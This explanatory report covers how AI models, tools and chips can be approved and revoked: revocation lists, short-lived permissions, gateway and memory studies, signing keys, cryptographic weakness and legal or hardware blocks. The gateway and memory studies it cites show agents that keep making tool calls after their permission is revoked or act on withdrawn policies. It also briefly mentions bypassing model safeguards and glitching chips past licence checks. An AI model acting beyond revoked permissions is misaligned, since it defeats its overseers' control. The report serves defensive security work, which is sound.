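Most browsers accepted a certificate if the revocation status service didn't answer. Adam Langley, who worked on Chrome, explained why in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014). Hotel Wi-Fi login pages often need a certificate, but the network blocks access to the status service. If browsers refused to connect without an answer, an attacker could also take down many websites by taking down one status service.

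Accepting unanswered revocation checks made the checks nearly useless, because an attacker who can intercept a connection to a website can usually block the check too. In ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), Langley compared such checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". An attacker could also mount a freeze attack by saving an answer from before the revocation and presenting it until it expired.

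The checks also let the authority learn which sites people visited, and each successful check took a median of about 300 milliseconds, according to Langley. Let's Encrypt's service had to handle about 340 billion requests a month at the start of 2025, according to APNIC.

### Compact lists pushed to browsers

Chrome replaced most online checks with a list of revoked certificates that it receives through its update system. An attacker must block this list continuously from the moment of revocation, but would need to block an online check only during the attack. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, describes the list as the main way to block certificates quickly in an emergency.

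Mozilla's *CRLite* reports that the list includes only about 35,000 of four million revocations, or 1%. The total number of revocations changes as revoked certificates expire and leave the revocation lists. In *Clubcards for the WebPKI*, Schanck (2025) counted over 8 million in November 2024, alongside more than 900 million valid certificates.

Firefox now covers all revocations in the public certificate logs. Since version 137, its desktop editions have used CRLite, which updates every 12 hours and downloads about 300 kB a day on average. The certificate authorities' full revocation lists total about 300 MB. As Mozilla moved more checks to CRLite, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds.

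CRLite stores revocations in filters, compact structures that can test whether an item is in a set but sometimes match an item that isn't. A second filter corrects the first one's mistakes. Mozilla can find those mistakes in advance because public logs list the certificates that exist. No such log exists for AI models, so the same method could wrongly block a private fine-tune that the catalogue's publisher had never seen. A catalogue of model digests is probably small enough not to need compressing.

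Langley's criticism also applies less to AI artifacts than to websites. He notes that for signed programs, a check that lets the program run when it gets no answer is still somewhat useful, because someone who can email a malicious program often can't intercept the recipient's connection to the status service. The same is true of a stranger who uploads a bad skill to a marketplace, but not of an attacker inside the clinic's network.

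### Permissions that lapse

Another remedy is to make permission short-lived, so that it ends unless somebody renews it. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, announced that any Let's Encrypt customer could choose certificates valid for 160 hours. Let's Encrypt offers them because revocation is unreliable, which can otherwise leave users exposed to a stolen key for as long as 90 days. According to ISRG's *We Issued Our First Six Day Cert*, these certificates don't include an address for checking revocation.

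Ordinary certificates' lifetimes are getting shorter too. The CA/Browser Forum (2025), an industry body that sets rules for certificates, approved a gradual cut in the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* gives 15 March 2029 as the date the 47-day limit takes effect.

For the clinic, a short-lived permission might be a signed statement that document reader 4.2 may run until Tuesday at noon. The supplier revokes it by not issuing another. Expiry also stops copies that nobody has listed, provided the machine requires a permission for everything it runs. Sigstore's short-lived signing certificates don't have this effect, because a model signed with one still verifies years later.

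The disadvantage is that every permission needs regular renewal, and a failure at the issuer eventually stops sound software. A revocation catalogue takes less work because one new version serves every machine. But if a machine refuses to run anything once its catalogue expires, a failure at the publisher has much the same result. Langley similarly argued that a long-lived certificate that requires a fresh status answer works like a short-lived one, but less efficiently.

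The clinic could use both, with a catalogue for all its artifacts and a daily permission for the document reader, which handles private letters.

### Choosing an expiry date

A shorter expiry exposes a freeze sooner but leaves less time to fix an honest outage before machines stop working. Let L be the catalogue's lifetime and f the interval between fetches, and assume that each fetch brings a newly signed catalogue. An attacker can hide a new entry for at most L. When an outage begins, the machine's copy is no older than f, so the machine can keep working for at least L − f.

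| Clinic | Lifetime (L) | Fetch interval (f) | A hidden entry lasts at most | The machine survives an outage of at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected | 12 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours | 6 hours |
| Connected | 24 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours | 18 hours |
| Connected | 7 days | 6 hours | 7 days | 6 days 18 hours |
| Offline | 35 days | 30 days | 35 days | 5 days |

For the connected clinic, a catalogue that lasts 24 hours seems reasonable if somebody can fix the connection within a working day. The offline clinic can't use a 24-hour catalogue, because it would be expired for 29 of every 30 days. With a 35-day catalogue, the USB drive can arrive up to five days late.

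A machine without a network is also harder to attack in some ways. A document reader can't leak letters over the internet when it is offline, but a model that misreads dosages is just as dangerous. When its catalogue expires, the clinic could therefore switch off only the functions that could do serious harm and leave the rest running while the IT manager gets a new copy.

### Has every gateway stopped?

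An AI agent often calls tools through gateways, programs that check each call and pass on those that are permitted. Gateways may keep their own copies of an agent's permission, so each one has to learn about a revocation. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, argue that a revocation shouldn't count as complete when a message arrives. They divide the process into six stages:

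| Stage | Evidence |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sending system has queued a signed message |
| C2 | The receiving system has acknowledged the message |
| C3 | The receiving system has verified and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway has applied the revocation and returned a receipt |
| C5 | No forbidden call has taken effect during a stated period |

The proposed contract counts a revocation as complete only if C0, C4 and C5 all hold. It comes with a proof that records up to C3 can't establish whether a revocation is complete. Two systems can have identical records up to that point even though every gateway in the first gets the message, while one gateway in the second misses it and lets a forbidden call through.

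The researchers ran the main test on 16 cloud machines. Two receivers each served four gateways, and the researchers blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its gateways let through all 112 calls assigned to them, out of 225 in total, and each of the 112 created a file or a database entry. The result was the same in 30 repetitions on each of two separate installations. No calls got through before the researchers blocked the connection or after they restored it.

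The 49.8% failure rate reflects how the researchers divided the calls, so it doesn't show how often this fault occurs. The result does show that a status page could accurately report "delivered" while half the gateways were open.

Liu and colleagues also tested a live agent on ten tasks and revoked its permission after its first tool call. When the gateway enforced the revocation, it refused all 31 calls the agent made afterwards. When the revocation reached only the receivers, the agent made 344 more calls, which caused 145 changes to files or databases. The agent passed the benchmark's own check in only 4 of 60 runs, so the test is better evidence of what a live agent can still do after an incomplete revocation than of how agents do useful work.

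A sender that treats an acknowledged message as delivered has no reason to resend it, so Liu and colleagues suggest resending when a gateway's receipt is missing. They simulated 1,000 gateways with an operator suppressing 20% of deliveries. Gateways with an independent repair route let through an average of 0.9 forbidden calls each, compared with 50.5 for gateways that polled a log. At 50% suppression, gateways with the repair route still let through few forbidden calls, but the route needed more messages than the researchers' preset limit.

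A revocation can't reach a gateway that stays disconnected, however often it is resent, but the gateway can still enforce an expiry date on its copy of the permission.

C5 is limited too, since it covers only the gateways on a known list and the calls made during the stated period. The clinic could still apply the idea simply. After revoking the document reader, the IT manager could try a harmless call, confirm that the gateway refuses it, and check the logs for letters sent later. The IT manager also has to decide whether to end a task in progress. Ending it at once makes sense if the tool leaks data, but a minor bug might justify letting it finish.

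### Withdrawn entries in an agent's memory

Some agents store facts and instructions in a memory that they search during later tasks. When a new fact contradicts an old one, many memory systems mark the old record as invalid but keep it for auditing. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested whether that mark stops an agent from using the record.

Researchers loaded five memory systems with a withdrawn policy and its replacement. In one scenario, the withdrawn policy allowed staff to send personal data to outside vendors and the new one prohibited it. The agent asked an ordinary question, received the closest records and chose an action. The tests covered nine scenarios and nine language models, with ten trials for each combination.

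Two systems, Graphiti and mem0, returned the withdrawn record in every scenario and ranked it above its replacement. Agents then took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials, or 43.1%. All nine models took it at least some of the time, at rates from 15% to 60%. The more capable models weren't consistently safer. A stronger model might not be safer either, because the agent received the text of both policies without the mark showing which was invalid.

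| Defence | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| An instruction to disregard outdated facts | 37.2% |
| A check on the agent's chosen action | 18.1% |
| A filter in code that removes marked records before the agent reads them | 0% |

The count was zero across all 1,620 trials because the agent never saw the withdrawn policy. The check on actions did worse, even though the researchers gave it the text of the withdrawn policies, which a real system might not have.

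The 43.1% figure doesn't describe memory systems in general. Mem0 normally filters out expired records, but the researchers had switched that filter off. Two other systems deleted the old record, and the fifth, Zep, didn't show applications which records were invalid. With identical data, switching off Mem0's filter alone turned 39 of 81 combinations of scenario and model from safe to unsafe.

A filter also works only if revoked records are marked. When Shen and colleagues supplied the policies as plain text and left each system to detect the contradiction, three of the five never recorded a revocation. Graphiti did so in four of nine scenarios and Zep in six. The researchers' own guard, which also looks for contradictory records, prevented every unsafe action on mem0 in this test, but on Zep it only reduced them from 364 to 315 out of 810. It also withheld 22 of 132 current records across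 the tested systems.

The same problem could arise with a revoked skill or tool. An agent that has already read the skill or tool's instructions may still have them in its working text, or may have saved a summary in memory, and stopping the tool doesn't remove either. The safest response is probably to end the agent's session and filter out any memory records that came from the revoked item. The filtering is possible only if the system recorded where each record came from.

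### What revocation can't recall

A revocation can only reach machines that take part in the scheme. Once a developer publishes open weights, anyone can keep a copy on a computer that never fetches a catalogue or requests permission to run them. Such a computer would not enforce an expiry date on the weights either.

Revocation doesn't undo earlier actions either. If the document reader sent letters to a stranger before the clinic stopped it, the stranger still has them. The clinic can at least use its logs from the exposure period to identify which patients to tell.

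## What does it take to maintain keys and catalogues?

An organisation can't approve or withdraw something it doesn't know it is running, so the clinic's IT manager needs a list of everything on the server. People do much of the work of maintaining the list, the keys and the catalogues.

### An inventory of models and tools

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. An AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) adds models and datasets. The two most common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, both have fields for a model's training data, licence and test results. In any format, the bill contains only what its writer declared.

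| Item | What a bill can record | What the bill can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version, digests, licence, declared training data | Whether the weights contain a backdoor |
| Fine-tune or converted copy | The parent's digest and the settings used | Whether the declared parent is the real one |
| Local tool or skill | Its files and the libraries it needs | What it will download later |
| Remote tool | Its provider, its address and the digest of its definition | Which code the provider is running today |

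CoSAI considered SPDX as a format for signed manifests but recommends OMS because SPDX does more than a signature needs. An organisation can use both. CoSAI also suggests computing a root digest, which is a single digest for the whole manifest, so that other documents can refer to a model by a short value.

When a developer withdraws a model, the most useful field in a bill of materials is the parent model's digest. Suppose a hospital group runs a quantized copy of its own fine-tune of base model B. If each model's bill contains its parent's digest, a search for B finds the fine-tune, and a search for the fine-tune finds the copy. A search by name could miss both. For public models, the digest search often fails at the first step because most models on Hugging Face have no documented parent.

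A bill of materials describes a system on the day it was written, and an agent may connect to a new tool the next day. The IT manager should therefore compare the inventory with the enforcement point's logs. Anything that appears only in the logs needs an owner, and anything that hasn't run for a year can probably be removed from the allow catalogue. The logs won't show programs on computers without an enforcement point, such as the OpenClaw agents that employees installed themselves.

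### Keeping a signing key

The clinic needs its own key to sign its allow catalogue, and anyone who copies that key can approve anything. A key in an ordinary file is easy to copy, so the clinic can instead use a hardware security module, a device that creates the key internally and never releases it. The computer sends the module a digest and gets back a signature, so a 14 GB model never has to pass through the module. Small USB versions are cheap enough for a clinic.

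The device prevents an intruder from copying the key, but one who controls the connected computer can still use the device to sign a malicious manifest. In the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, the attackers altered the software while the company was building it, and the company's normal process then signed the result. CoSAI cites this attack as an example of what leaked keys allow, but it is a poor one because better key storage wouldn't have helped.

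Using different people and machines for building and signing gives some protection against this kind of attack, provided the signer checks something independently. The Linux distributions Debian and Fedora build packages from source on their own machines before signing them. Repeating a large model's training is expensive, so its signer has to rely on other evidence. CoSAI recommends one signed statement at the end of training and another at publication. If the model's digests differ between the two, somebody changed it in between, and the signer can ask why.

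An organisation can also require signatures from several people. If k of n keys must sign, a thief needs k keys, and the owners can lose up to n − k keys and still sign.

| Keys that must sign | Thefts that still don't let a thief sign | Losses that don't stop the owners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 of 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 2 |

Requiring two of three keys is a sensible choice for a hospital group. The clinic might require only one of two, with the spare in a safe, because it is more likely to lose a key than to have one stolen. Both arrangements depend on keeping the keys separate, since three keys in one administrator's desk drawer give about as much protection as one.

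### Stolen credentials and valid signatures

Many publishers never handle the key that signs their work, because the registry signs it for them. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) surveys how public package registries do this. Registries for programming languages generally accept uploads from anyone with an account. The registry's signature shows that a download matches the upload, which protects against a tampered mirror but not against a thief with a publisher's upload token, because the registry signs the thief's uploads too.

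Some registries also publish provenance attestations. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a company that makes image-recognition software. The first malicious releases came through the project's own automated release process, so they had valid attestations. The attackers uploaded later releases with a leaked token, and these had no attestations.

The difference helped investigators sort the releases afterwards. A user's machine could also have refused any Ultralytics release without an attestation, which would have blocked the later batch but not the first.

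Several registries offer "trusted publishing", which replaces long-lived upload tokens with short-lived ones that the registry issues to a specific automated process. A thief can no longer steal a token and use it months later, but Nesbitt points out that whoever takes over the process can still publish. The JavaScript registry npm had tied permission to publish to a repository's name instead of its permanent ID, so somebody who later acquired the name could presumably have inherited the permission. In October 2026, npm began cancelling permissions that nobody had validated within 48 hours.

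### Who reads the log?

A transparency log can expose a signature that its supposed signer never made, but somebody has to look. Let L be the entries in the log under an organisation's identity and R the releases that its staff approved. The suspicious entries are

L \ R,

the ones in the log with no matching approval. A program can compute this every few minutes. The list R has to come from a separate record, such as the release manager's decisions. If it comes from the build system, an attacker who controls that system adds the malicious release to both lists, and the difference is empty. The first Ultralytics releases would have passed such a comparison.

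Somebody with the authority to revoke then has to receive the alert and decide whether it is real. If nobody opens a Friday-night alert until Monday, the attacker has the whole weekend. A log that nobody watches doesn't shorten the attack, though it still helps investigators later.

Watching a log also misses some attacks. A thief who steals a plain signing key can sign without creating a log entry, unless users' machines require proof of one. An impostor who signs under a similar name won't appear in a search for the exact name. The clinic can leave most of this work to its suppliers, but it should ask them who gets the alerts.

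### Recovering from a theft

If somebody steals a developer's signing key, the developer has to revoke it and then work out which signatures are genuine. It's simplest if the developer kept its own record of every release, on a system the thief couldn't reach:

1. Stop using the key and publish its revocation.
2. Compare each signed release with the separate record of digests.
3. Sign the genuine releases again with a new key.
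4. Give users the new key by a route that doesn't depend on the old one.
5. Tell users which false releases exist, so they can check whether any have run.

Step 4 is much easier if the developer distributed a backup key in advance. A message signed only with the stolen key doesn't help, since the thief could have sent it.

After a signing key is stolen, the developer might hope to revoke only the signatures made after the theft. This requires knowing when the theft happened and having an independent timestamp on each signature, because a thief can backdate signatures by changing a computer's clock.

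At the clinic, a digest entry for a model approved well before the theft remains sound because the bytes are the same ones the IT manager tested, but a signer entry for that developer has to be removed at once.

### Replacing old certificates on Windows

Keys and certificates also need replacing even when none have been stolen. Microsoft's *Preparing the Windows ecosystem for next-generation code signing* (2026) announced in August that the certificate authority behind the signatures on Windows files would expire on 19 October 2026. Microsoft planned to replace it, then move to stronger algorithms (RSA-3072 and SHA-384) by the end of the year and to signatures designed to resist quantum computers in 2027.

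Microsoft's tests found applications that fail after such a change, even though Windows itself accepts the new signature. The risky habits include:

- accepting only a certificate with a particular name, issuer or digest
- requiring a particular algorithm, such as SHA-256 or RSA-2048
- trusting two files only if their certificate chains match
- keeping a private list of trusted certificates that nobody updates

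An allow catalogue can easily have the first fault. If the clinic's security software identifies Microsoft by the digest of its old certificate, it may refuse the next Windows update, including any security fixes. Microsoft advises developers to ask Windows whether it trusts a file and to ignore the details of the certificate.

That advice suits most applications, but it's too loose for a catalogue, because Windows trusts files from many publishers. A signer entry has to identify a specific publisher. It could do this by name, leaving Windows to check the certificates, or by listing the old and new certificates together during the changeover. Either way, the IT manager should test a file with the new signature before the old certificate goes out of use. Microsoft also suggests asking vendors whether they have tested their products with the replacement certificates.

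### What the factoring of RSA-896 means for old keys

An RSA public key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key and sign as its owner. On 19 September 2026, Weis published the two 135-digit factors of an 896-bit challenge number (*RSA-896*, 2026). Weis, who works at Anthropic, had used the company's Claude model to adapt existing factoring software to GPUs. The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to one GPU working for about 30 years (Eisele, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, 2026).

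The best publicly known method for such numbers, the number field sieve, takes time roughly proportional to

exp(1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3)).

Scaling up from 30 GPU-years gives a rough idea of the work for longer keys.

| Key length | Work compared with 896 bits | GPU-years |
|---|---|---|
| 896 bits | 1 | 30 |
| 1,024 bits | About 30 times | About 900 |
| 2,048 bits | About 35 billion times | About 1 trillion |

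By this estimate, an organisation with 2,000 similar GPUs could break a 1,024-bit key in five or six months. The formula ignores memory, which becomes a serious obstacle for larger numbers, so the true time could be longer. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Weis considers 1,024-bit keys vulnerable to many organisations with data-centre GPU fleets. It also describes 2,048-bit keys as out of reach of ordinary computers.

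An attacker who computes a private key from the public key doesn't need access to the owner's hardware module or safe, so neither helps, and no alarm goes off. The remedy is to search the inventory for 1,024-bit keys, including old trust anchors on machines and in devices, and stop accepting them. Signatures made years ago with such a key also lose their value unless an independent timestamp shows their age.

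The estimate for 2,048 bits covers only the public method, and better methods may now exist. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the affected algorithms, but they said that the public faces no immediate threat and that the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, years earlier than previously planned.

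### Moving to post-quantum signatures

Three days earlier, NSA (2026), the US agency that protects national security systems, had advised the operators of those systems to speed up the same move. It told them to inventory their cryptography, including digital signatures and firmware checks. NSA gives firmware high priority because some devices have the signature check built into hardware that nobody can update, so a server the clinic buys now might still rely on the same check in ten years.

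*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. An executive order has brought the deadline for federal agencies forward from 2035 to 2030. Neither requirement binds a clinic, and the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommended "a measured approach" for most users.

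In November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, found the attack hopelessly impractical at present, because it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest version of ML-DSA. The group expects the attack to improve but doesn't know whether the improvements will ever matter in practice.

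CIRG recommends continuing the transition to post-quantum cryptography, because quantum computers could break today's systems with far fewer resources. It advises using the highest security level an application can support, and encourages hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics. A machine accepts a hybrid-signed manifest only if both parts of the signature verify, so a forger has to break both schemes. The largest ML-DSA signature is about 4.6 kB, which is negligible next to a 14 GB model but may matter on a small device.

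The clinic's digest entries should be less affected than its signer entries. A match with a stored digest depends only on the hash function and on the catalogue being genuine, not on the publisher's signature. SLH-DSA, one of the NIST standards that the companies call unaffected, builds its signatures entirely from hash functions, which suggests that the common hash functions are sound. The clinic still has to protect the catalogue's own signature, and should choose software that lets it change the signature algorithm.

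### Running a catalogue

There seems to be little published experience of running a shared catalogue for AI artifacts, so most of what follows is inferred from older lists and the failures described in earlier sections.

The person who wants an artifact knows what it is for and can propose it, but somebody else should approve it, because the proposer has a reason to overlook its faults. Approval should require the evidence that the catalogue entry records. Some companies already work this way with outside software. One engineer described scanning an unsigned component, running extra checks and then signing the report, so that later users could rely on the company's signature instead of the missing one.

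Revoking an artifact has to require less evidence than allowing it, because waiting for proof leaves a dangerous artifact running. One person on call should be able to block an artifact alone, and a second person should review the decision by the next working day. If nobody reviews it in time, the case should go to a manager and the block should stay in place, because otherwise a missed review would put a leaking tool back into service.

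The person on call should have a separate emergency key that can only add entries to the revocation catalogue. Anyone who stole or abused that key could stop the clinic's software but couldn't approve malware.

A supplier whose product is blocked should be able to see the reason and appeal, with evidence, to somebody who didn't make the decision. A wrong entry may have the wrong digest, cover too many versions or come from a false alarm. The correction must go out as a new catalogue with a higher version number, because machines that guard against rollback will reject the previous one. Each machine gets the correction only when it next fetches the catalogue, so the correction can take as long to reach every machine as the wrong entry did.

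Drills show whether these procedures work. The IT manager can approve a harmless test program, start it on every machine, then revoke it and record how long each machine takes to stop it. In a second drill, the manager can pretend that someone has stolen the catalogue's signing key and replace it everywhere. This is more disruptive but will probably reveal more problems, such as a backup server that hasn't received the new key. For incidents that go beyond the catalogue, CoSAI has an AI Incident Response Framework, released with its signing guidance (OASIS Open, *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing*, 2025).

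Secure Boot offers weaker protection when nobody maintains its lists. Summarising NSA guidance, the security company Eclypsium describes machines with expired certificates from 2011, few useful revocation entries or even the manufacturer's test keys, which make the check easy to defeat. Eclypsium blames operations more than technology, since most IT teams find Secure Boot hard to understand.

### Why organisations sign but don't verify

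Signing software is much more common than verifying signatures. Kalu, Singla and colleagues (2024), in *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security*, interviewed 18 security practitioners at 13 organisations. All 18 said their final products were signed. Only three described verifying signatures on external components, and two, from the same organisation, verified the signature on a build before deploying it.

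Ten of the interviewees considered signing a strong guarantee of where software comes from, and most weren't sceptical about it. But one engineer said of a team's signed code changes, "If somebody stopped signing their commits, I don't think much would really happen." Another had found no customer who checked the signatures on the company's container images.

The most common complaint, from ten people, was managing keys, including getting public keys to the people who need them. Five mentioned a lack of expertise and three a lack of money, time or engineers. At one company, signing hundreds of container images a day took considerable engineering effort. Two said that management gave them no incentive. People described vulnerabilities, accidents and attacks, but their organisations usually fixed the immediate problem, and only one changed how it signed.

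These interviews were about ordinary software and were mostly with security specialists, several of them from a conference committee in the field. Typical companies probably verify less. The pattern also makes economic sense, since a company can show customers its signature, while checking somebody else's component takes staff time and usually finds nothing.

CoSAI offers publishers a further but doubtful incentive to sign, saying that it makes them "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures". A signature proves which model a company released, and an injured customer could use that proof against the company. One of Kalu and colleagues' interviewees said that a senior executive at their organisation could be sued personally over a false statement about its software.

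A shared revocation catalogue is hard to fund because everyone benefits from a good one, including those who don't contribute. Microsoft can maintain its driver blocklist as part of Windows, but no company has the same position across models, runtimes and tools. Fees from publishers would give the catalogue's staff a reason to be lenient with them. Subscriptions would exclude small organisations unless the entries were free and customers paid for support or faster alerts. Staffing is the main cost. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person at a desk around the clock takes about five employees, allowing for holidays and illness. Having staff on call at home costs less, but they respond more slowly.

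### A minimum for a clinic and for a hospital group

CoSAI describes three maturity levels for signing. The first uses a signature to tie a model to its creator. The second links each model to the models and data it came from, and the third adds structured claims that software can check against an organisation's policy. Partners will often be at different levels, so an organisation at the third level needs a rule for models that arrive with only a basic signature.

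The clinic can stay at the first level for its own signatures. A hospital group that trains its own models needs at least the second level, or it won't be able to find the models derived from a bad one.

| Task | Clinic | Hospital group |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A spreadsheet with each item's owner, version, digest and parent | AI-BOMs made automatically and compared with the logs every day |
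| Catalogue key | A USB hardware key, with a spare in a safe | Hardware modules, with two of three people signing |
| Approval | The IT manager, with a colleague checking anything that handles patient data | A reviewer outside the team that built or requested the item |
| Emergency block | Two people who know how to do it | A rota on call day and night, with a limited key |
| Transparency log | Left to suppliers | Automatic alerts for the group's own identities |
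| Ageing keys | No 1,024-bit keys, and questions to vendors about replacements | A full inventory of algorithms and a dated plan to replace them |
| Drills | One test revocation a year | A test revocation every quarter and a key replacement every year |

If the clinic used digest entries for everything, it would have to approve about 40 releases a year. At two hours each, that takes two working weeks. If the IT manager can't spare the time, using fewer tools would be better than approving releases without testing them.

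## Could approval of models be enforced by law or by hardware?

The clinic's IT manager decides what goes on the clinic's lists and can switch the checks off. A government could instead decide which models may run on everyone's machines, even if the owners disagree. It could order companies to withdraw a model or require chips that stop working without permission. The US government has already issued a withdrawal order, but the published proposals for the chips are only designs.

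### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline to comply (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). Officials had reportedly found ways round the models' safeguards (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). Anthropic said the directive didn't specify the security concerns. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

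This block didn't need a revocation catalogue, because Anthropic hadn't published the weights and could withdraw the models itself. A similar order against the developer of the clinic's open-weight model could stop downloads from the developer's page, but the copy on the clinic's server would still run.

The order also affected other companies. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and launched it broadly only after the government agreed. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that the government now licenses frontier models without any law that says so. The president's executive order of 2 June explicitly stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration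 to explain how it judges a model's risk. *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, describes that process as unpredictable and opaque.

### Three bills that would allow a block

Three proposals in Congress would give the government the legal power to enforce approval of models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares them.

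| Proposal | How the government could block a model | Who would test models | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Secretary could stop the release of an unacceptably dangerous model and issue emergency orders | Government evaluators inside the companies | Discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican |
| MONITOR Act | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Independent organisations | Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December |
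| FRONTIER Act, revised | The government could block dangerous models | Independent organisations | Representative Lori Trahan leads it, with no Republican formally on the bill |

None of these bills is law. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Its sponsors also promise civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs.

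The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Trahan has since revised, shows in detail how an emergency order could work. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in a single incident, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage. The procedure has these steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order. If the danger is too urgent, the developer gets no warning.
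2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order.
4. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it after making a new finding of imminent risk.

An order would name the developer and the model. Unless it stated otherwise, it would also cover any fine-tuned, quantized, pruned or merged version, and any later model trained largely on the original's outputs. A list of digests can't cover derived models in this way. Even with such an order, investigators would still need lineage tests to find them.

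### What would a legal block rely on?

Emergency orders under the July text rely on punishment. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years. These penalties should work well against a large company with staff and property in the United States, but less well against someone abroad using an anonymous account.

The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew about the order and acted together with them. A site that kept hosting the model for the developer might fall into that last group, but a hobbyist who ran a saved copy alone probably wouldn't.

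The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions where necessary, so the orders would form an official list of barred models. But the list would identify models by name, and the clinic's enforcement point can't reliably act on a name. The Commerce Department could add the digests of known copies and sign the list as a revocation catalogue. Organisations that wanted to obey could then block those files automatically.

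The developer must also be able to stop its own systems. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill, would require this of the largest developers. A supporter quoted by the Office of Representative Lieu says that no law currently guarantees that developers can do this.

### Chips that stop without a licence

Orders and fines don't help if the government can't find the machine or its owner doesn't fear punishment. Some researchers therefore want the chip itself to enforce the decision. James Petrie's 2024 proposal for offline licensing would change the firmware of existing AI chips so that they stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator renews their licence from time to time. The owner could carry the licence to the chip by hand, so the chip wouldn't need an internet connection.

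Many chips already run only firmware signed by the manufacturer, and some also refuse older versions. However, Petrie and Aarne (2025) warn in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that an attacker with physical access may bypass the signature check by disturbing the chip's voltage at the right moment. The chip then runs altered firmware that does not require a licence.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, tries to solve this by building thousands of small security circuits into each new chip. Each circuit works independently:

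1. When the chip powers on, the circuit has a usage allowance of zero. It generates a nonce.
2. The chip's owner sends the nonce to the authoriser, which might be a regulator.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce.
4. The circuit verifies the licence with a public key built into the chip, then increases its allowance.
5. Every operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the circuit stops doing its part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data.

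If each licence allows g operations, n licences allow n × g before the circuit stops. An old licence can't add more operations, because it contains the wrong nonce. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the parts of the chip those circuits control. Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an NVIDIA H100.

One of Petrie's calculations assumes a million chips with 1,000 circuits each, and two licences per circuit per day. The authoriser would have to sign 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Its signing keys would therefore be in constant use, which makes them harder to protect than a key in a safe.

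*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposed design, called flexHEG, in which a second processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world. This guarantee processor can inspect the data going in and out and enforce rules, for example that a very large training run must include safety tests. A sealed enclosure protects both chips. If somebody tampers with it, the device erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the AI chip.

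Whoever controls the rules could change them through firmware updates. A device might have to install an update at a set interval, such as every three months, or stop working. An owner who wanted to avoid a new rule could then delay it only until the next required update.

| Design | Already available in 2025 | Still only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | Signed firmware and protection against older versions | Firmware that requires a licence |
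| Embedded off-switches | The basic circuit components | A chip that contains the security circuits |
| FlexHEG | Confidential computing | The complete guarantee processor and enclosure |

### Licensing a chip or licensing a model

A licence from the basic off-switch lets a chip run anything, including a dangerous model that a government has revoked. The government could refuse to renew the chip's licence, but that would stop every other model on the chip too. The clinic could lose its referral summaries because another customer of the same cloud company had run a revoked model.

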